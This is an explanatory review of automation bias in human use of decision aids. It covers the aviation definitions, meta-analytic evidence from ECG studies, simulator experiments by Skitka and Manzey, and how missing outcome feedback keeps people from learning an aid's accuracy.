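# Automation bias in AI-assisted decisions: what causes it, how it is measured, and what happens when people never learn the right answer

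## What automation bias means and where the idea came from

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of seeking and weighing other information. The machine can be any decision aid, meaning a system that gives advice while a person makes the final decision, such as a cockpit alarm or a language model. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, described the bias among pilots in the 1990s. Research has since spread to medicine, the military, public administration and everyday chatbot use.

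Doctors reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) provide a simple example. An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and a computer can print its own interpretation next to it. Goddard (2012), *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, describes a 2009 experiment by Southern in which some residents (doctors in training) read ECGs with a wrong computer interpretation and others read them with none. Of the 56 residents who saw the wrong interpretation, 17 recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw only the tracing. The residents who saw the wrong interpretation also had the tracing and could have checked one against the other. Similar mistakes have affected patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted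 wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, patients got heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

### The definition from aviation

The founding definition of automation bias comes from a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which pilots flew simulated routes in highly computerized cockpits. It covers the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which here means accepting the computer's message without checking the other instruments.

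The errors come in two kinds. A commission error is following advice that is wrong, as when pilots in a simulator followed an automated checklist and shut down a healthy engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the decision aid did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

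The founding work contains a small ambiguity that still causes trouble. The 1998 wording defines the bias as the errors themselves. A longer version by Mosier and her co-authors, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, defines it as a tendency that results in errors. Under the first definition, automation bias exists only where something has gone wrong. Under the second, a pilot who never checks the computer is biased on every flight, including the many on which the computer is right and no error reveals the habit.

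Both versions apply only when the person had something to check against. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when no other instrument contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. For them, the contradictory information must be something that a person properly trained for the role could recognize as contradictory with some effort. They also exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload made checking impossible. That exclusion is sensible for assigning blame, but it fits poorly with the many experiments that treat workload as one of the causes of automation bias.

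### Complacency, trust and reliance

Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its real error rate warrants. An operator who checks an automated system less and less while doing other jobs is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey brought them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency where several tasks compete for an operator's attention. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as reading an ECG. The distinction between the two ideas is still unclear, and some later reviewers use the words interchangeably.

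Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, adopt Lee and See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. One way to measure it is the reliance rate, the share of cases in which a person adopts the aid's answer when it differs from their own. Trust does not always predict reliance, so asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do with its advice. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti summarize, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI system, but still relied on it.

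Some human factors writers use "reliance" more narrowly. Dixon, in a 2006 paper that Goddard cites, used "reliance" for how people respond when a machine signals that all is well, and "compliance" for how they respond when it signals that action is needed. In those terms, omission errors come from too much reliance and commission errors from too much compliance. Research on AI advice generally uses "reliance" for both.

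In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two errors people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it beyond what it can do, and disuse is neglecting it out of distrust when it would do better than the person. Automation bias is a form of misuse. Researchers study disuse separately, as "algorithm aversion", and this work grew quickly after Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm err will avoid it even when it outperforms human judgement. A doctor who ignores a correct warning can harm a patient as badly as one who follows a wrong warning, so a fall in reliance is not in itself an improvement.

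### What the first systematic review found

In a systematic review published online in 2011 and in print in 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt tried to find out how often automation bias occurs. Goddard's doctoral thesis sets out the same review at length.

Goddard searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010 for English-language papers published in any year. Removing duplicates left 13,821 records. Reading titles and abstracts cut these to 467, of which 119 seemed worth reading in full. The final set had 74 studies, ten of them found through citations and personal correspondence. Each study had to observe people using automated decision support and report on how well they used it, such as whether their decisions got worse when the advice was wrong. She excluded purely technical papers, studies of group decisions, and studies that reported only patient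 outcomes. A second reader screened a sample of 100 abstracts and accepted all 13 that the first reader had accepted, plus four more.

About 30 of the studies came from healthcare and about 26 from aviation, while the rest covered military systems, general computer use and other fields. Few set out to study automation bias. The effect usually appeared as a side result in research on whether a decision aid helped, and in most of the studies the aid did help overall.

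Only four of the 74 studies were similar enough to pool. All four compared people who received wrong output from a computer with a control group that did not. Three were about ECGs. The fourth asked nurses to catch errors in orders for children's drug infusions. Its control group worked from handwritten orders, so that study compares two order formats more than it compares advice with no advice.

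| Study | Wrong decisions with the faulty computer output | Wrong decisions in the control group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 (ECG) | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai 2003 (ECG) | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Sowan 2006 (drug orders) | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Southern 2009 (ECG) | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
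| Pooled | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

The pooled risk ratio of 1.26 means that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent in relative terms, with a plausible range from 11 to 44 percent. In the raw counts, people with faulty output were wrong 54 percent of the time and people without it 42 percent, a gap of about twelve percentage points. The cases were hard, and many people would have got them wrong without automated advice.

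The evidence behind the estimate is also weaker than its confidence interval suggests. In two of the four studies, the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The counts are of decisions rather than people. In Tsai's study, for example, thirty physicians produced all 360 readings. Four studies were also too few for the usual test of whether unfavorable results had gone unpublished. It is reasonable to conclude that wrong computer readings of ECGs mislead some doctors, but there is little basis for applying the 26 percent figure to other aids or professions.

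Goddard regarded negative consultations as the clearest sign of automation bias. In these cases, a person's first answer was right, but they changed it to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The count therefore excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. In the four studies that allowed this count, negative consultations made up 6 percent (Friedman, 1999), 7 percent (Westbrook, 2005), 8 percent (Berner, 2003) and 11 percent (McKibbon, 2006) of cases. The gains from advice were larger where she reports them. In Friedman's study, the aid led clinicians to the correct diagnosis in 12 percent of cases, twice as often as it led them to abandon one. In Westbrook's, the share of correct answers rose from 29 to 50 percent.

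Those small percentages can mislead because they appear to be shares of all cases, including those in which the clinician's first answer was already wrong. If only 29 percent of the clinicians' first answers in Westbrook's study were right, and 7 percent of all answers went from right to wrong, then the clinicians lost about a quarter of their right answers. None of the four studies had a control group for this measure, so we can't tell how many clinicians would have changed a correct answer on a second look anyway. McKibbon's clinicians also chose their own information sources, which is closer to looking something up than to being given an answer by a machine.

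The review also collected factors that seemed to make the effect worse or better. Goddard judged that trust in the aid was possibly the strongest driver, and that confidence in one's own judgement reduced the effect. Inexperience, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure all appeared to increase reliance on wrong advice, though in one study harder trials made people look more closely. People were also more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently. Results looked better when the aid updated its stated confidence with each piece of advice, when it gave information rather than commands, and when users understood how it reached its advice. Training and accountability had mixed results. Two studies found that holding people accountable made them more vigilant, but a third found that only people who already *felt* accountable made fewer errors. Many of these findings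 rest on one or two experiments each, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as established causes.

The most important gap in the review is that the studies rarely stated how accurate the decision aid was. So readers can tell that people followed wrong advice, but usually not whether following the aid's advice was a bad policy.

### How "over-reliance" took over

That gap became more serious as the definition changed. Romeo and Conti define automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations", and similar wording is now the common short definition. This differs from the aviation definition, in which Mosier and her colleagues described a way of handling information. A researcher can at least partly observe that by recording whether the pilot looked at the other instruments. Over-reliance means adopting the aid's answer more often than would give the best expected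 result on the information available, and nobody can establish that without knowing how accurate the aid is and how well the person would do alone. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an aid that is right 99 times in 100, and who cannot tell which suggestion is wrong, will follow some wrong advice but may still be doing as well as anyone could.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 peer-reviewed experiments from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Twenty of the 35 appeared in 2023 and 2024. Healthcare was again the largest field, with 11 studies, followed by national security with five. Romeo and Conti excluded preprints and conference papers, which is a considerable loss because computer scientists often publish at conferences. The experiments most often measured agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. Others counted how often people switched completely to the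 AI's answer, or estimated how much weight they gave it.

Counting how often people agree with wrong advice has two weaknesses, both already visible in the older studies. The count includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided, and it ignores what the same people gained when the advice was right. Not every study found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reported that participants followed an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found no automation bias, and pointed to confirmation bias, in which people favour advice because it agrees with their existing beliefs rather than out of deference to the machine.

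Other writers apply the term to organizations as well as individuals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and argues that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organization. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three crew members. On this account, organizational choices made long before the operators were on duty explain much of what happened.

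### Weak and strong automation bias

In recent philosophical work, Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms according to what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, the person follows the machine without consulting evidence that was within reach. In strong automation bias, which they regard as deference, the person has attended to that evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more authoritative than their own.

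They illustrate the strong form with a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. Of those changes, 29 were for the better and 38 were negative consultations.

The paper considers the objection that these experts may have been unsure of their own answers, in which case deferring to a system that had served them well looks rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that excessive trust depends on how well people's reliance matches the system's real abilities, as shown by the outcomes, and not on their self-confidence. They add the case of a loan officer who knows that an AI scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular earnings but still accepts its assessment of such an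 applicant.

The loan officer is a convincing example because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the machine in this case. The general reply is less convincing. Outcomes can reveal excessive trust only over a long run of decisions, because even someone who sensibly follows a better-informed adviser will sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A margin of 38 to 29 is weak evidence either way. The paper also cites a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among players who had judged that a partner would very likely not cooperate, 6 percent chose to cooperate when they had no advice, and 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. So people do act on a machine's advice against their own assessment, but whether they do so too much depends on how good the advice is.

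The International AI Safety Report gives the account with the widest official audience. More than 100 experts helped prepare this survey of the evidence, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". This definition, too, treats the reliance as excessive. "Discounting" fits the strong form better than the weak one, since people cannot discount information they never looked at. The report classes automation bias as a risk to human autonomy because it discourages people from reasoning and verifying for themselves. It adds that people show the bias "in some contexts", and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

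Its main evidence is a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The first result suggests that people were saving effort, and the second that they trusted the AI, so the experiment supports both of the usual explanations.

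### Knowing when the machine was wrong

All of these definitions depend on somebody knowing the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome against which a decision can be judged. In an experiment, the ground truth is available because the experimenter chose the questions. The person making the decision may never see it. Outcome feedback means being told the ground truth after a decision, and it is often missing in ordinary work. For example, a doctor who prescribes blood thinners because of a false ECG reading may see the patient do well and take this as a sign that the machine was right.

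Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the two experimentally. Their participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and only they came to rely more on assistants with a good record than on assistants that had been wrong every time.

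The first group's reliance was at least roughly calibrated, meaning that it rose and fell with the aid's actual accuracy. Calibrated reliance is high when the aid is almost always right, so a person who overrules half of such an aid's advice is as badly calibrated as one who obeys a useless aid.

Researchers disagree about why people so often fall short of this, and they offer three explanations. One is that people stop checking the evidence that would reveal the machine's mistakes, because relying on a machine that is usually right saves effort. Another is that people rarely find out when the machine was wrong, so their experience gives them no reason to rely on it less. The third is that much of this reliance is reasonable, because an aid that is right more often than the person would be alone is worth using even if the person sometimes follows wrong advice.

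## The view that people stop checking what the machine does

The oldest explanation of automation bias is that people stop checking what the machine does, and human factors researchers have developed this idea in two ways. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described people using the machine's answer as a shortcut to save mental effort. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described people's attention shifting away from whatever the machine monitors, often without their deciding to shift it.

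These accounts overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should check less when checking is laborious, even if they have nothing else to do. If their attention is drifting, they should have the most trouble when other tasks compete for it, and they may keep opening the right screens after they stop taking in what is on them.

### The machine's answer as a shortcut

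The aviation definition describes the computer's message as a mental shortcut. Comparing several instruments takes time and concentration, while the computer has already produced an answer that is probably right. Accepting that answer gives nearly the same results for much less work. People who do this only have to believe that checking will rarely change the decision, not that the machine is infallible. "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," Skitka and her colleagues wrote, in a passage that Aviation Today quoted.

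Skitka's group also offered social explanations. People tend to put less effort into a task when they share it with others, and the group suggested that the same happens when they share it with a computer. People may also treat the computer as an authority because they think it is smarter than they are. The authority explanation fits the view less well than the rest, since a person can check everything carefully and still defer to the computer.

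In a flight simulation study published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people less vigilant. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the results in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and named the button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students therefore knew which to believe if the aid and the gauges disagreed.

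Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65 percent), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

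The aid still helped overall. The table below shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not list the unaided students' score on the six events with false instructions, but it equals their total minus their other scores.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
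| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses than those without it where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed, a net gain of five. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, this advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five.

Accounts of this experiment give different percentages, and the confusion starts in the NASA report itself. Its discussion lists the aided students' accuracy as 65 percent on the events that the aid missed. The correct figure is 59 percent, because the students missed 2.44 of the six events. They followed false instructions 65 percent of the time, so the 65 percent in the discussion looks like an error rate placed in the wrong sentence.

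The comparison is good evidence that having an aid made people miss events, since students without one caught nearly all of them. It is weaker evidence about why, because the researchers did not record where the students looked. Aided students rated the task as no easier, reported just as much effort, and did no better at tracking the target, so there is no sign that they used any attention they saved for something else.

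The students also underrated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events and was right in 94 percent of its instructions, but they put both figures at about 82 percent. They followed an aid they thought was wrong almost one time in five, which is easier to explain as a habit of acting on the prompt than as exaggerated faith in the machine. Their beliefs did make some difference. The more often students thought the aid gave bad instructions, the fewer errors they made. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility, or made them more accurate, made more errors, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. But the students answered these questions after flying, so their answers may partly describe how they had flown.

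In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, adding a second crew member had no significant effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Some students flew alone and others flew in pairs, with the co-pilot doing multiplication problems as well as monitoring the instruments.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Skitka's students did worse when the aid gave a false instruction than when it gave no prompt. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied this contrast directly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let participants get used to an aid that worked correctly, then gave some of the participants wrong advice ("automation wrong") and others none ("automation gone"). They treated errors after wrong advice as automation bias and errors after missing advice as complacency.

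Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. One likely reason is that people who expect a diagnosis and get none have to go back to the raw information, while people who get a wrong diagnosis don't have to. This difference depends on people noticing that the advice is missing. In the flight simulation, a missed problem looked the same as no problem because neither produced a prompt, and students missed two in five of the events that the system failed to flag.

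### Attention that moves elsewhere

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed an attentional model in which complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) later explained how experience drives that process and tested it in two experiments, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

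The process begins when close monitoring seems unnecessary or difficult. This depends on the person (such as how readily they trust machines), the situation (especially how many tasks they have to do at once) and the machine (especially how reliable it has been). People then pay less attention to the raw information behind the machine's output. They may look at fewer instruments or take in less from the ones they look at.

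When people check less and the machine is right, they save effort and the outcome is fine, which encourages them to check even less the next time. Manzey and colleagues compare this loop to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because taking less care has no visible consequences. The more reliable the machine is, the longer the loop can continue without interruption.

Eventually the machine gives wrong advice or misses a problem. By then the person knows too little about the situation to notice, so they follow the wrong advice (a commission error) or miss the problem too (an omission error). If they find out, they trust the machine less and check it more, which is the opposite of what happens after a success. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

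This is the most persuasive version of the view. It explains why a very reliable aid can be dangerous when it fails, and why a warning in training may not be enough, since every uneventful shift afterwards seems to contradict it. It also does not require people to be lazy. Attention is limited, and it usually makes sense to move it from a display that never shows anything wrong to a task that needs doing.

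### Recording what people check

To test the model, researchers need to know what people looked at before they accepted the machine's advice. Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. When an alarm went off, participants had to work out the cause and order the right repair. The readings they needed stayed hidden until clicked, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer kept a complete record of which ones each person opened.

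In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for several hours, then worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 diagnosed every fault alone. The other three groups had an aid during the middle three blocks. One version of the aid gave only a diagnosis. Another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated version carried out those actions once the participant agreed. The researchers warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

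When the aid worked, participants diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while the group without an aid got about 91 percent right. Participants with the aid also kept checking its diagnoses. On average they opened 93.5 percent of the readings strictly needed to verify a diagnosis, and this share did not fall over time. They did drop readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues considered sensible because it saved work without harming the diagnosis.

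People with the most automated aid showed some signs of cutting corners. They settled on a diagnosis in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds in the other aided groups, although all of these groups got the same diagnostic help. They also did less to verify the most complicated faults. They usually opened the readings but tended to skip the test adjustments that would have distinguished two similar faults.

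At the end of the fourth block, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid accepted the diagnosis. Of the 14 people working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly.

Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading, although the model would lead us to expect that all of them had failed to check properly. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis went through the readings at their usual pace.

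### Three routes to the same error

That result suggested some people had looked at the contradictory readings without registering them. In a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked the student what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and what those readings had shown.

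Eleven people accepted the wrong diagnosis, and their answers pointed to three different routes:

- *Incomplete cross-checking.* Six people had not opened all the readings that they needed.
- *Looking without seeing.* Four people had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they had shown.
- *Discounting contrary information.* One person had opened the readings, could report the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

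By comparison, only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. Manzey and colleagues compare looking without seeing to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something right in front of them because their attention is elsewhere.

These results fit the attentional model well, because ten of the eleven errors seem to involve a loss of attention. But three of the four people who looked without seeing said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been far too low. They may have missed the true value, or they may have accepted the diagnosis for some other reason and then filled in the value that fit it. A questionnaire given after the decision cannot distinguish these explanations, and four people is a very small sample.

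### What one failure does to later checking

The second experiment also compared the effects of good and bad experience with the aid. All 88 participants used the most automated aid, and all received a wrong diagnosis at the end. Before that, half had received five correct diagnoses and half 20. Within each half, some had also seen the aid fail at the start of the session.

| Earlier experience with the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
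|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20 percent) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5 percent) |

People who saw the aid fail once early on checked more thoroughly afterward. Among those who worked with the aid for the longer period, people who had seen it fail opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for people who had not. Participants who saw the failure rated their trust in the aid much lower right afterward, and their ratings slowly recovered as it worked properly again, but their checking stayed close to complete for the whole session.

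The results give much less support to the other half of the model, in which trouble-free use gradually reduces attention. Trust rose while the aid was working, but checking did not fall significantly from one block to the next, and people who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than people who had seen five. In the first experiment, the only decline was in checking readings that people could safely skip. Manzey and colleagues point out that complacency in real workplaces builds up over months or years, and that a few hours in a laboratory may be too short to reproduce it. That is a fair defense, but the loop at the center of the model is still supported more by its plausibility than by these experiments.

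The counts are also small, since the contrast between 20 percent and 5 percent comes from eleven people. But two earlier studies from the same laboratory, in 2008, point the same way. Between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks.

A failure can only have this effect if people notice it. In the simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants soon discovered that the diagnosis was mistaken. Many real aids give users no such sign of an error.

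### How hard it is to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in some single-task studies and argued that multitasking is not the main problem. The task in those studies was usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, and verifying the machine's answer usually took a lot of mental work.

Some automated aids are harder to check than others. A pilot can check an altitude warning by glancing at the altimeter, but a doctor checking a computer's reading of an ECG has to read the ECG, which is the job the computer was supposed to make easier. This is a burden even when the doctor isn't busy, and a busy schedule makes it worse. Lyell and Coiera focus on the total load on a person's thinking, which both multitasking and difficult verification increase, so they suggest that designers concentrate on reducing that load.

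Manzey's first experiment offers some support. Participants opened 97.6 percent of the necessary information when a fault took two readings to verify, and 93.1 percent when it took three or four. The share fell to 91.1 percent when they also had to make test adjustments. Participants checked less as verification became harder, though they still checked even the hardest faults fairly thoroughly.

Neither multitasking nor difficult verification seems necessary for automation bias, since people can fail to check even when checking is easy or when they are not busy. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, found both omission and commission errors, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made them more common. Skitka's students could verify an instruction with one glance at a gauge and still followed most of the false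 ones, although they also had a joystick task that needed constant attention. Lyell and Coiera caution that studies report the bias in very different ways, and that few test it statistically against a group without an aid.

### What happens when disagreeing takes work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the large annotation experiment that the International AI Safety Report relies on, tests the effort-saving explanation more directly. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked each value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong.

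The researchers randomly varied three things. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value. For some, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10 percent. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

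People who had to enter the right value rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones, as the effort-saving explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct ones. The two changes roughly canceled out, with accuracy at 68 percent in the group with the extra work and 66 percent in the group without it. The difference was not significant in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

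So the extra work made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had good reason to, but no worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Everyone had to do the same checking to decide whether a value was correct, and only those who said "incorrect" then had more to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of making it more work to disagree with a machine than about the effect of making it more work to check one. In many workplaces, disagreeing takes considerable extra work. A loan officer who overrides a credit score, for example, may have to write a justification, while one who accepts it does not. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another fix them.

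The rest of the experiment is less favorable to the view. If people were holding back effort, the bonus should have helped, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and few could win it, and Beck and colleagues also think participants may already have been trying their best. Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful later, whereas one failure in the life-support simulation had a lasting effect. This is probably because no red light followed a mistake in this experiment, so participants would know an early suggestion was wrong only if they had caught it themselves.

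The kind of mistake also mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82 percent of suggestions with a garbled number and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent when spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Many of the people who missed these last mistakes had probably looked at the right table but did not know enough to see the problem. The low rate may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to check caused by verification complexity. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

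A comparison of studies also provides some evidence for the effort-saving explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that give reasons for their output, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that found no bias used experts working on tasks from their own field. This suggests that some of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to try hard. However, experts differ from online workers in knowledge as well as motivation, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

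### People who look and still follow the machine

The view that people stop checking explains why Skitka's students missed events when no prompt appeared, and why some participants in the life-support simulation accepted a diagnosis without opening the readings. Checking also matters with newer systems. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI software that shortlists job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they checked the software's recommendations.

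The theory has much more trouble explaining the errors of people who do look. Across Manzey's two experiments, 29 people accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had first opened every reading they needed to reject it. The theory can account for most of these people by saying that they looked without seeing. But if skipping the evidence counts as a lapse of attention, and so does examining it and drawing the wrong conclusion, almost any error will seem to confirm the theory. Researchers can avoid this only by measuring attention separately from the error. Manzey and colleagues timed each reading and asked people what they had seen, but they asked that question only in the second experiment, where it applied to five people. For the 11 in the first experiment, the only evidence of inattention is that their pace did not change.

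The life-support simulation was also an unusually favorable test for an attentional explanation. The readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis outright, and the participants had spent hours learning what the readings meant, so anyone who took them in should have known what to do. Evidence in medicine is often less clear. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment, for example, had certainly examined the tissue before they replaced some of their own estimates with the machine's. Reminding them to look at the slide would have helped little, because they had already formed a judgment from it and were willing to give that judgment up.

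## The view that people rarely learn when the machine was wrong

People who defer to a machine need some idea of whether it is right more often than they are. According to the second explanation of automation bias, they usually have no good way to find out. The machine's mistakes may be too rare to notice, or may come to light years later or never, so someone can use an aid every day and learn little about its accuracy.

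This explanation attributes automation bias mostly to the situation rather than the person. In Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional loop, people look at less and less as the automation keeps working without incident. Without feedback, people may study all the information they have and still learn little, because they don't find out the right answer.

### What people need in order to learn

People can learn an aid's accuracy from experience only if they find out the right answer soon enough to connect it with the advice. The outcome must also reflect whether the advice was right, not luck or what the person did because of the advice. Finally, the cases must include enough errors to show how common errors are.

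Many jobs do not meet these conditions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point to college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking, where it takes a long time to see whether a model's prediction was right. A college that turns an applicant away never sees how that applicant would have done there.

In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) asked why people have so much confidence in judgments that research has found to be poor. They argued that people are often rewarded for poor judgment. People tend to act only on favorable judgments, so they see only how those turn out, and many turn out well for reasons unrelated to the judgment. Their mathematical model of this process showed that people would become overconfident and stay that way under a wide range of conditions. Einhorn and Hogarth were writing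 about people's confidence in themselves, but their argument also applies to confidence in an aid, because someone judging an aid has the same outcomes to go on.

Hogarth later called such situations "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his predictions always came true because his hands were carrying typhoid from one patient to the next.

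Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the distinction more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person later has to judge. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random variation, and wicked if they differ systematically.

Their main example is a manager who uses a test to choose employees. If the manager hires only people with high scores, nobody finds out how people with low scores would have performed. If the new employees get excellent mentors, they may do well even if the test is useless. And if the local university lowers its admission standards without the manager noticing, past experience with its graduates becomes a poor guide to new ones. Users of an AI system face a similar problem whenever its developer replaces the model behind it.

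More experience helps with random variation, since chance evens out over many cases. It helps much less with a systematic difference, because each new case has the same gap as earlier ones.

### Errors that are too rare to notice

Even in a kind environment, people can take a long time to learn that a good aid makes errors. Suppose an aid is wrong 5 percent of the time and its users always learn the right answer immediately. The chance that a user sees no errors in the first 20 cases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Those users would have good reason to believe that the aid had never been wrong.

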